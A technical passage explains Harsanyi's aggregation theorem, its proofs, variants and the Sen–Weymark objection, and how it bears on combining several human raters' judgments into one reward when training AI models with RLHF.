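# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the weighting of raters' rewards in AI training

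## The problem of combining several raters' judgments into one reward

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a single ranking made on behalf of a group of people, called the social ranking. If every person and the social ranking follow expected utility theory, and the social ranking treats two risky prospects as equally good whenever everybody in the group does, then the social ranking can be represented by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem is best known as an argument for utilitarianism. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) credits Harsanyi with the first compelling case for the adding-up part of utilitarianism, which Mill and Sidgwick had taken for granted. Writers on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, cite the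 theorem because training a model usually requires one number for each of its outputs, and the people who judge those outputs disagree.

Suppose a user writes that they have had a headache for two days and asks what to take. Answer A names a common painkiller and the dose in two sentences. Answer B gives the same advice and adds a long paragraph on when a headache needs a doctor. Two raters (people whose judgments of a model's outputs are used to train it) read both. Ana prefers A, which is what she would want with a headache. Ben prefers B because he is thinking of the rare reader whose headache is a sign of something worse. Training requires one reward for each answer. If A's reward is higher, the model shifts towards short answers for everyone, including Ben. Giving both answers the same reward is also a decision, because it leaves the model as it was. The raters' choices don't show how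 much either of them minds if the other's preference wins.

### Lotteries and risk utility

Economists' standard method for measuring strength of preference uses a person's rankings of lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with one entry. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about people whose rankings of lotteries satisfy four axioms.

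- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if the person prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which they are indifferent between M for certain and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
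- Independence: if the person prefers L to M, they still prefer L after someone mixes the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both.

For anyone who satisfies all four there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value,

$$U(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(x_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the lottery yields outcome $x_k$. The usual name for $u$ is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility; risk utility is a shorter one.

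The continuity axiom also gives us a way to measure it. We can add a third answer, C, in which the model declines to discuss health at all. Ana ranks A first, B second and C last. We give A the value 1 and C the value 0, then ask her what chance of getting A, and otherwise C, would be exactly as good as getting B for certain. If she answers 90 per cent, B has the value 0.9 for her. Ben ranks B first, A second and C last, so for him B has the value 1 and C the value 0. He finds getting A for certain exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of B, and otherwise C, so A has the value 0.4 for him.

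The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Any function $a\,u + b$ with $a$ positive reproduces the same ranking of lotteries, which means that Ana's preferences leave both the zero point and the unit of her scale open. A change of zero point does no harm when someone adds her numbers to Ben's, because it raises all three totals equally. A change of unit can reverse the result:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
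| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Ana, in units a tenth the size | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Sum with Ben's row unchanged | 10.4 | 10 | 0 |

Ana's preferences are the same in both of her rows, but B has the higher total in the first sum and A in the second. Choosing between the sums requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Rankings of lotteries do not contain such comparisons. Harsanyi's theorem has the same limitation. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a theorem of this kind cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility already has a meaning of its own.

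### The Pareto principles

Expected utility theory governs each ranking separately, and a Pareto principle ties the social ranking to the individual ones. The literature uses several such principles, which are easy to confuse. Under Pareto indifference, if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the social ranking. Strong Pareto adds that if at least one individual prefers the first of two lotteries and no one prefers the second, the social ranking prefers the first. Unanimity requires only that if every individual strictly prefers one lottery to another, the social ranking does too. In training, this means that an output every rater strictly prefers to another should get the higher reward.

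Harsanyi used Pareto indifference, and proofs that start from another condition usually use it as a step. The proof in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) starts from strong Pareto, which implies Pareto indifference, and then works with the latter. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* takes a weak-preference version from a 1997 theorem by Zhou. This version requires the social ranking to put x at least as high as y whenever everyone does. Applying this condition in both directions also gives Pareto indifference.

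Applied to the answers alone, these principles give the refusal the lowest reward, since both Ana and Ben put it last, but leave open how A and B should be ranked. Lotteries add further constraints, because people who disagree about outcomes can still agree about gambles. For example, a medium-length answer D might be worth 0.93 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben. Ana prefers D to B, and Ben prefers D to A, but both prefer a fair coin toss between A and B to D, since the toss is worth 0.95 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben. A social ranking that respects unanimity over lotteries must therefore put the toss above D. If the ranking also follows expected utility, its value for D has to lie below the midpoint of its values for A and B. Together, such constraints over all lotteries force the social value to be a weighted sum of the raters' values.

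### How raters' choices become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most common method for training AI models on human judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, which starts with a language model already trained to produce text.

Each rater first sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. When raters rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs. Each record in the resulting dataset contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. In the standard formulation, records omit the rater's identity, so Ana's and Ben's comparisons are pooled.

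The developer then fits a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score. The fit relies on an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y \text{ chosen over } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y)\, -\, r(x,y'))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73 per cent of their comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so here too the zero point is arbitrary. The unit, however, comes from how consistently raters choose one answer over another, not from lotteries. As Halpern and colleagues stress, the fitted function also has to extrapolate a long way, from the answers that raters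 saw to answers nobody has judged, from the sampled prompts to new ones, and from the hired raters to a wider population.

Last comes the policy, the trained model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The developer adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

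The outer average runs over prompts. Inside it, the first term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty. If nothing else limits the policy, the best one multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. The size of the reward gap between two answers therefore matters, as well as which answer is ahead. With $\beta$ at 2, a lead of 0.5 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7, and a lead of 2 multiplies them by about 55. Halpern and colleagues warn that mistakes in combining raters' judgments that look minor in the reward model can grow at this stage.

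Harsanyi's theorem is relevant to the first term of that objective. A policy is a lottery over outputs, and this term scores it by the expected value of $r$, as an expected-utility social ranking would. The penalty has no counterpart in the theorem.

Nobody in this procedure decides how much weight to give Ana's view relative to Ben's. The method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgment. That is reasonable when raters mostly agree, but when they don't, fitting the reward settles the conflict, and the policy ends up optimising what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls "an implicit aggregation rule". Alignment researchers use Harsanyi's theorem to argue about what that rule should be.

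### Who cites Harsanyi, and for what

An early appeal to Harsanyi's theorem concerned coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to have a powerful AI act on what humanity would endorse after reflection. In the forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, AlexMennen recommends putting everyone's utility functions on an agreed scale and adding them up, and claims that any other method can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone. The post replaces Pareto indifference with unanimity and the assumption that everyone prefers some option C to some option D, which together imply it, given continuity. If everyone is indifferent between two options A and B, then mixing a tiny chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B makes everyone strictly prefer the first mixture, so by unanimity the AI does too. This holds however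 small the chance is, so by continuity the AI cannot strictly prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that it cannot strictly prefer A to B.

Readers of the post questioned its premises. Some pointed out that it assumed a fixed population with fixed preferences, and AlexMennen then added that assumption to the text. A harder case in the comments involves two agents who each have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight. One gains only if most of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other only if it becomes staples. An AI that must leave neither of them worse off in expectation has to prefer a fair coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. No expected-utility ranking can do that, because it values the toss at the average of the two outcomes. One suggestion was to toss the coin first and then build an ordinary expected-utility AI for the winner.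 The reply was that such an AI would not represent what the two agents jointly wanted.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider several principals (individuals, companies or states) who build one agent to act for all of them. They cite Harsanyi for the claim that, when the principals share their beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a policy that cannot be improved for one principal without making another worse off maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. They show that this fails when beliefs differ, as Critch (2017) had already argued in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. They therefore start from the theorem but do not recommend it as it stands.

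Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, is much more enthusiastic about the theorem, which he considers the best justification for utilitarianism. He thinks it is an extremely strong argument that group decisions should be utilitarian to the extent that groups can decide rationally. He grants that the theorem is about coherent governance, whereas utilitarians are mostly trying to state their own values. He also grants that it requires giving each person some weight but not a fair weight, though he thinks other considerations can push the weights towards equality.

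All of these writers reason about an idealised agent whose makers already have everybody's utility function. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, apply the theorem to RLHF. They want the reward model to recover average utility, the mean of the raters' utilities for an output, and they cite Harsanyi to justify that target. Their statement of the theorem also requires the social ranking to treat users symmetrically, which gives equal weights. They then substitute average utility for $r$ in the policy objective. They concede in a footnote that their utilities are over outcomes that are certain, not over lotteries. This concession is important because Harsanyi's theorem sums risk utilities, and raters who compare one finished answer with another never rank a lottery.

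*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats Harsanyi's theorem as the field's usual technical argument for aggregating preferences, and names Critch, Russell and Demski as examples of researchers who appeal to it. The paper rejects this argument, in part because raters in training often report judgments about a standard such as harmlessness rather than their own welfare.

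Anyone who wants to rest a sum or an average of raters' rewards on the theorem has to answer these questions:

1. What follows from the premises, exactly, and do they guarantee that the weights are positive, or equal?
2. Is the weighted sum utilitarian? *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists decades of dispute over the theorem's ethical meaning. The best-known objection comes from Amartya Sen and John Weymark. As Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, summarises it, Harsanyi did nothing to connect risk utility with well-being, that is, with how good an outcome is for a person.
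3. What should a rater's score measure?
4. Do raters, or trained models, rank lotteries by expected utility?
5. What becomes of the sum when raters hold different beliefs about what an answer will lead to, or differ in how much they care about later outcomes?
6. What does a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons, choices from many raters treated as if one person had made them, actually add up?
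7. If the result is not average utility, which data or methods would recover it?
8. Who chooses the common unit and the weights, and on what grounds?
9. How much of the case for a particular sum then comes from the theorem, and how much from the answers to the other questions?

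## What the theorem says and why it holds

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi derived the weighted sum from three premises: each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the social ranking does too, and Pareto indifference holds.

Choose any risk utility $u_i$ for each of the $n$ individuals and any risk utility $w$ for the social ranking. Then there are numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

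$$w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, u_i(x) + b.$$

The $a_i$ are the weights. The constant $b$ has no effect on the ranking and appears only because the zero points are arbitrary. The equation also holds for lotteries, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Harsanyi took his axioms from a 1950 paper by Jacob Marschak, whose list differs a little from the usual four. Marschak requires a complete ordering, continuity, at least four prospects no two of which are indifferent, and a version of independence for indifference. This last axiom says that if two prospects are equally good, mixing each with the same third prospect in the same proportion gives two equally good mixtures. Harsanyi thought the second and third axioms almost trivial. He considered the last decisive, because it turns an ordering into a scale on which differences have meaning. By the social ranking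 he meant one person's judgments about social welfare, not a vote or the view of a collective mind. In training, the nearest counterpart to that person is whoever decides what the reward should be.

### A proof for finitely many outputs

Suppose there are $m$ possible outputs. Each utility function is a vector of $m$ numbers, one per output, and each lottery is a vector of $m$ probabilities. The expected utility of lottery $p$ for rater $i$ is the dot product $u_i \cdot p$, which is the sum of each output's utility times its probability. The rater's preference between $p$ and another lottery $q$ depends only on the difference $z = p - q$. The rater prefers $p$ if $u_i \cdot z$ is positive and is indifferent if it is zero.

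The entries of $z$ sum to zero because the probabilities in $p$ and in $q$ each sum to 1. Conversely, any non-zero vector whose entries sum to zero is a positive multiple of the difference between two lotteries. Its positive entries have the same total as its negative entries with the sign reversed, and dividing each set by that total gives the two lotteries.

We can now split $w$ into two parts, $w = s + t$, as we can any vector. Here $s$ is a combination of the raters' vectors and the constant vector $(1, \dots, 1)$, so it has the form $\sum a_i u_i + b$. The other part, $t$, is at right angles to all of those vectors, so its dot product with each of them is zero. Three facts about $t$ finish the proof.

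1. Since $t$ is at right angles to the constant vector, its entries sum to zero. Unless $t$ is itself zero, it is therefore a multiple of the difference between two lotteries.
2. Since $t$ is at right angles to every $u_i$, every rater is indifferent between those two lotteries. By Pareto indifference the social ranking is too, so $w \cdot t = 0$.
3. But $w \cdot t = s \cdot t + t \cdot t = t \cdot t$, which is the sum of the squares of $t$'s entries. A sum of squares is zero only if every entry is zero, so $t = 0$ and $w = s$.

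The medium-length answer D illustrates the proof. D was worth 0.93 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben, and both are indifferent between D and a lottery with roughly a 61 per cent chance of A, a 36 per cent chance of B and a 3 per cent chance of the refusal C. Once a developer has set rewards for A, B and C, Pareto indifference therefore fixes the reward for D. If A, B and C were the only answers, Pareto indifference would not restrict their rewards, because two weights and a constant can match any three rewards in this case. The theorem starts to restrict the reward when the outputs outnumber the raters by more than one, and a prompt has far more possible answers than any pool has raters.

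The vector proof is short, but it gives little sense of why the result is a sum and not, say, a product. A two-person argument by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explains this better. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is indifferent between the tosses, so the tosses are equally good.

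If the social value of both getting coconuts is set at 0, the toss in which Ann and Bob win or lose together is worth half the value of both getting their fruit. The other toss is worth half the value of Ann alone getting hers plus half the value of Bob alone getting his. Since the two tosses have equal social value, the value of both gaining together equals the value of Ann's gain plus the value of Bob's. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the social ranking has to follow Ann's own ranking of lotteries, so the social value of her fruit must be her utility for it multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

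This argument works only if one person can receive an outcome without the other. It does not apply when raters judge a single shared answer, because Ana and Ben both receive whatever answer the model gives. The vector proof covers this case because it does not require them to receive separate outcomes.

### The signs of the weights

The conditions so far allow negative weights. If there is only one rater, a reward that reverses all of that rater's preferences still satisfies Pareto indifference, with a weight of −1. Harsanyi conceded in a note that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate. Any of several postulates would work, and they give different guarantees. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, calls the weak-preference condition from Zhou's theorem "semistrong Pareto".

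| Condition on the social ranking | Weights that can represent it |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | None negative |
| Unanimity, if all raters share at least one strict preference | None negative, at least one positive |
| Strong Pareto | All positive |

In vector terms, semistrong Pareto means that if $z$ sums to zero and $u_i \cdot z \ge 0$ for every rater $i$, then $w \cdot z \ge 0$. Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, then implies that $w$ is a combination of the $u_i$ with non-negative weights, plus a constant. Under strong Pareto, the same lemma gives, for each rater, a set of non-negative weights in which that rater's weight is positive. Each set reproduces $w$, so their average does too, and the average gives every rater a positive weight.

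The row for unanimity matters most in practice because people usually have unanimity in mind when they say that a reward should respect its raters. A reward that copies Ana's utility and ignores Ben's satisfies unanimity, because any output that both strictly prefer is one that Ana prefers, and so the reward ranks it higher. Strong Pareto rules this reward out if there are two lotteries that Ana finds equally good and Ben does not.

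### Scoring outputs by the worst-off rater

The theorem also excludes some rules that look fair. Take three new outputs, A, B and C, and two new raters, Carla and Dev. A is worth 1 to Carla and 0 to Dev, B is worth 0 to Carla and 1 to Dev, and C is worth 0.4 to each. A developer who wants to leave neither rater badly off might score an output by the lower of its two values. The developer can extend this rule to lotteries in two ways, either by taking the minimum for each output and then averaging over the lottery, or by calculating each rater's expected utility and then taking the minimum.

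| | Carla | Dev | Minimum per output, then average | Minimum of expected utilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Even chance of A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Even chance of C or B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Taking the minimum of the two raters' rewards for each output gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0 and 0.4, which can be maximised in the ordinary way. The best policy then always gives C, although Carla and Dev both prefer a coin flip between A and B, which gives each of them an expected reward of 0.5 instead of 0.4, so unanimity over lotteries fails. Pareto indifference still holds, because no two different lotteries over these three outputs leave both raters indifferent. The minimum rewards are therefore a weighted sum of the raters' rewards, but the weights are −2 for Carla and −2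 for Dev, with a constant of 2.

Taking the minimum of expected utilities puts the coin flip above C, as both raters want, but the resulting ranking violates independence. It puts C above A, by 0.4 to 0. When each is mixed with B with probability one half, the order reverses, because the mixture of C and B scores 0.2 and the mixture of A and B scores 0.5. Such a reversal is impossible under independence, so no assignment of rewards to outputs can reproduce this ranking. The ranking also changes over time, with the coin flip above C beforehand and C above either outcome once the coin has landed.

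Every positively weighted sum avoids both faults. If Carla's weight is $a$ and Dev's is $b$, the coin flip scores $0.5(a+b)$ and C scores $0.4(a+b)$, so the flip scores higher for any positive weights. Independence holds because a lottery's score is the average of its outputs' scores.

Economists call the two ways of taking the minimum ex post and ex ante. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that an ex ante criterion respects people's unanimous preferences before the outcome is known. An ex post criterion respects their unanimous preferences over final outcomes and adds a decision principle for society, such as expected utility. They show that the two criteria are compatible under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where people may hold their own probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem fails to carry over to uncertainty for essentially the same reason.

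Multiplying the two raters' values has the same problem as taking the minimum. If the product is taken per output, A and B score 0 and C scores 0.16, so C again ranks above the flip. The product of expected utilities also reverses its ranking when B enters the mixture, as the minimum does. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* makes the related point that neither of two well-known solutions to bargaining problems, Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, amounts to picking the best option under a social ranking that follows expected utility.

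Of the three outputs, only C guarantees something to both raters, but it never maximises a positively weighted sum of their rewards. With any positive weights, the coin flip between A and B scores higher than C, and either A or B scores at least as high as the coin flip. A developer who wants C has to give up either unanimity over lotteries or expected utility for the social ranking. In 2013 Yves Sprumont dropped the expected utility requirement and axiomatised an egalitarian rule in place of the sum.

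### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy strong Pareto, and so do weights of 1,000 and 1. A weight also means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the reward it multiplies, since multiplying Ana's reward by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

The weights need not be unique either. Suppose a third rater, Cem, has a utility function that is the average of Ana's and Ben's. Adding up all three utilities with weights of 1 gives the same totals as weighting Ana and Ben at 1.5 each and leaving Cem out, so the same ranking fits both equal weights and a weight of zero for Cem. With Cem included, some weights can even be negative in a ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, which guarantees only that at least one set of positive weights fits. Nobody can therefore recover the weights from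 a finished reward function when some raters' utilities are combinations of others', which is bound to happen if there are more raters than outputs being compared.

The theorem also concerns only a single profile, meaning one fixed list of individual rankings, so it does not connect the weights for one list with the weights for another. Suppose a developer gives a rater a weight of 10 if that rater's favourite answer is the longest one, and a weight of 1 otherwise. For any given set of raters, the result is a positively weighted sum and all of Harsanyi's premises hold. Yet if Ben's favourite changes from the longest answer to a shorter one, his weight drops from 10 to 1. Amartya Sen objected in 1986 that a proper derivation of utilitarianism has to determine the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply.

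Mongin (1994) answered this part of Sen's criticism in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* with a multi-profile version. It considers a rule that produces a social ranking for every possible list of utility functions. It adds a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the rule's ranking of two lotteries to depend only on the utility numbers that people attach to those two. When there are at least three outcomes, if the rule also satisfies Pareto indifference and all its social rankings follow expected utility, then the same weights apply to every list and are unique up to a common positive factor. Semistrong Pareto again makes the weights non-negative, and strong Pareto makes them positive.

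Mongin's proof shows that such a rule can depend only on the utility numbers. Ranking lotteries therefore means ranking lists of $n$ numbers, one for each person. The independence axiom also holds for these lists, and a continuous ranking that satisfies it orders the lists by a weighted sum of their numbers.

The extra condition is stronger than it looks, because the rule takes utility numbers as its input, and rankings alone do not supply them. With fixed weights, the social ranking then depends on Ana's unit, as the sums for her and Ben did. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, by d'Aspremont and Mongin, makes this dependence easier to see by keeping people's preferences fixed and varying only the numbers that represent them. In that setting, the independence axiom for lists of utilities is equivalent to an invariance condition. The social ranking must stay the same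 when each person's scale gets a new zero point and all the scales get one common new unit, but it may change when a single person's unit does. A rule of this kind therefore presupposes a common unit. With a common unit, a symmetry condition gives equal weights.

### The gap in the original proof

Harsanyi's own proof was incomplete. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, he relied implicitly on a condition now known as Independent Prospects. It requires that, for each individual, there are two lotteries such that the individual prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. Switching between these lotteries changes only that individual's utility, which makes it possible to isolate that individual's weight. In a group of Ana, Ben and Cem, no such pair exists for Cem, because he is indifferent between any two lotteries whenever Ana and Ben both are.

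Zoltan Domotor (1979) and Kim Border (1981) showed that the theorem holds without the condition, and the vector proof for finitely many outputs does not use it either. Mongin notes that most of the early proofs included a requirement of this type, and that Coulhon and Mongin found in 1989 that none of them needed it. Other work on the condition includes Michael Resnik's "A Restriction on a Theorem of Harsanyi" (1983), which Fishburn cites in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984).

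Later authors widened the theorem's scope. Border's 1985 version covers probability distributions over infinitely many outcomes, and Coulhon and Mongin assume little more than that prospects can be mixed. Selinger (1986) and Weymark (1994) prove the theorem using results about systems of linear inequalities, much like the argument from Farkas' lemma. Hammond published another proof in 1992, and *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* refers readers to it for details. Independent Prospects is still useful, though not for Harsanyi's purpose. When it holds, the weights are unique once the scales are fixed. D'Aspremont and Mongin credit this point to Fishburn and to Coulhon and Mongin.

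### When a Pareto principle holds only approximately

A fitted reward model will hardly satisfy any Pareto principle exactly. If the theorem collapsed at the first small violation, it would have little bearing on training. Nascimento proves that it does not collapse. Fix a scale for the social utility $w$, and suppose that whenever every individual ranks one lottery at least as high as another, $w$ places it at most $\varepsilon$ lower. This is true exactly when there are non-negative weights and a constant for which

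$$\Big|\, w(x) - \sum_{i} a_i u_i(x) - b \,\Big| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \quad \text{for every lottery } x.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the exact theorem under semistrong Pareto. A parallel result holds for Pareto indifference, with weights of any sign. Nascimento shows that, for suitable weights, the gap between $w$ and the weighted sum varies by at most $\varepsilon$ from its lowest to its highest value. Setting $b$ in the middle of that range leaves at most $\varepsilon/2$ on either side, which explains the factor of one half. For lotteries over finitely many outputs, the distance from $w$ to the nearest sum with non-negative weights is exactly half of the largest violation.

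We can illustrate the bound with Carla and Dev by adding a refusal that is worth 0 to both. Suppose the developer uses a reward that is 70 per cent average utility and 30 per cent the lower of the two values. The reward is then 0.35 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for the refusal. Both raters are indifferent between C and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A, a 40 per cent chance of B and a 20 per cent chance of the refusal. The reward for this lottery is 0.28, 0.12 less than for C. No violation is larger, so some weighted sum lies within half of this, 0.06, of the reward everywhere. A sum with a weight of 0.35 for each rater and a constant of 0.06 achieves this, giving 0.41 for A and B, 0.34 for C and 0.06 for the refusal.

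The two reward functions are close but disagree about which output is best, and training can magnify the difference. The best policy contains the factor $e^{\beta r}$, so if two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ everywhere, the odds they produce between two outputs can differ by a factor of up to $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$. With $\beta$ at 20, the blended reward multiplies the odds of C against A by about 2.7, while the weighted sum cuts them to about a quarter, an elevenfold difference. Whether a violation of 0.12 is small therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises.

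It also depends on the range of the reward. An $\varepsilon$ as large as the whole range allows any reward, because some constant is then within $\varepsilon/2$ of every value. Nascimento gives an example, adapted from Weymark, in which one rater prefers output 1 to outputs 2 and 3, the other has the opposite preference, and both are indifferent between outputs 2 and 3, which might be the same text in two layouts. If the reward is 0 for output 1, 0.9 for output 2 and 1 for output 3, it is within 0.05 of a weighted sum of the raters' rewards. If output 2 gets 0 instead, the reward depends entirely on a distinction that matters to neither rater, and no weighted sum fits it better than a constant does.

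The approximate version of strong Pareto is much weaker than the exact one. A reward identical to one rater's can satisfy the approximate version for every positive $\varepsilon$, because adding the other rater's reward with a tiny positive weight hardly changes any value. Positive weights that fit only approximately are therefore no evidence that every rater influenced the reward.

Nascimento also considers a condition closer to how a cautious developer might reason, in which the developer follows the raters only when each of them prefers one lottery to another by at least some threshold, which may differ between raters. For finitely many outputs, the reward is again a weighted sum plus an error. The error varies by at most the weighted sum of the thresholds, so this bound depends on the weights. Comparing thresholds across raters requires an interpersonal comparison.

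These results relax the Pareto principles but keep expected utility for both the individuals and the social ranking. Nascimento credits McCarthy and colleagues (2020) with a result that also allows violations of independence. Under smoothness assumptions, the social ranking can then still resemble a weighted sum among lotteries that differ only slightly.

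## Whether the weighted sum is utilitarian

Classical utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total well-being. Harsanyi's theorem produces a weighted sum of risk utilities. The two coincide only if each person's risk utility is a linear function of that person's well-being, so that one more unit of well-being adds the same amount of risk utility however well off the person already is. The theorem has no premise about well-being, so it cannot establish that the function is linear. Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark made it more precise in 1991. Greaves rejects the objection but says that Sen and Weymark's view appears to be the dominant one in the literature.

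Even if risk utility is linear in well-being for everyone, the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism, in which the weights may make one person's well-being count for more than another's. Greaves, like most participants in the debate, accepts this criticism and sets it aside, along with Sen's point that the weights can depend on the utilities they multiply. The main dispute is about the scale for a single person.

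### Sen's objection

In 1975 Harsanyi criticised economists who wanted social welfare to depend on how equally welfare is distributed. He argued that his theorem makes social welfare a linear function of individual welfare, which leaves no room for a separate concern about equality. Sen replied in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that the theorem does not address these economists' claim. He first raised Peter Diamond's doubt that a social ranking should obey expected utility at all, since fair procedures may matter as well as outcomes. He then granted the axioms for the sake of argument. Social welfare is then linear in what Sen calls V-values, which are risk utilities, but someone who says that social welfare is non-linear in individual welfare need not mean V-values.

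Sen illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about two social states, x and y. One speaker estimates how well off each of two people would be in each state and recommends x, although total welfare is higher in y. When asked about lotteries over these positions, the speaker follows expected utility and reports different numbers.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in x | 2 | 5 | 7 |
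| Welfare in y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| V-values in x | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| V-values in y | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The speaker is consistent, because the recommendation follows the sum of the V-values, as expected utility requires, even though it goes against the sum of the welfare numbers. The V-values already include the speaker's dislike of inequality, since the first two units of welfare are worth 4 on the V-scale and the last five are worth only 3.

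The V-values in this conversation belong to Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, the impartial-observer theorem, which concerns how someone would rank social states given an equal chance of being anyone in them. Fleurbaey and Mongin say in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) that Sen's objection also applies to the aggregation theorem, and they quote two later versions of it. In 1977 Sen wrote that the theorem yields "only linearity". In 1986 he complained that it has no independent concept of individual utility and that its conclusion is therefore much weaker than classical utilitarianism.

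Sen argues that defining utilities so that they are good only for adding cannot settle whether utilitarianism is right. An axiomatic argument for utilitarianism, he writes, would have more content if it started further from its destination. He does not propose applying a non-linear formula to risk utilities, and says that doing so would be grotesque.

### The square-root example

Suppose everyone's risk utility is the square root of their well-being. Such people satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory, but they are cautious. An even chance of 9 units of well-being or none has an expected risk utility of 1.5, the same as 2.25 units for certain, so they would accept 2.25 units in place of a gamble that offers 4.5 on average.

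Compare two outcomes for two such people. In one, the first person has 9 units of well-being and the second has none. In the other, each has 4.

| Well-being of the two people | Total well-being | Risk utilities | Sum of risk utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

A classical utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome because its total well-being is 9 rather than 8, but Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights, is higher for the equal outcome, at 4 rather than 3. All of Harsanyi's premises hold, so the theorem applies, but the ranking it supports isn't utilitarian in the classical sense. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk classify it as prioritarian, because a gain in well-being counts for more when it goes to someone who has less.

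Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, puts the objection in general terms. Any increasing function of a person's risk utility ranks outcomes in the same order. If we square the risk utilities in the example, we get 9, 4 and 0 in place of 3, 2 and 0, and nobody's preferences change. The squared scale can even rank lotteries, provided that we take the expected value first and square it afterwards. Let $v_i = \varphi_i(u_i)$ be person $i$'s rescaled utility, where $\varphi_i$ is any increasing function. Harsanyi's formula then becomes

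$$w(x) = \sum_i a_i\, \varphi_i^{-1}\big(v_i(x)\big) + b.$$

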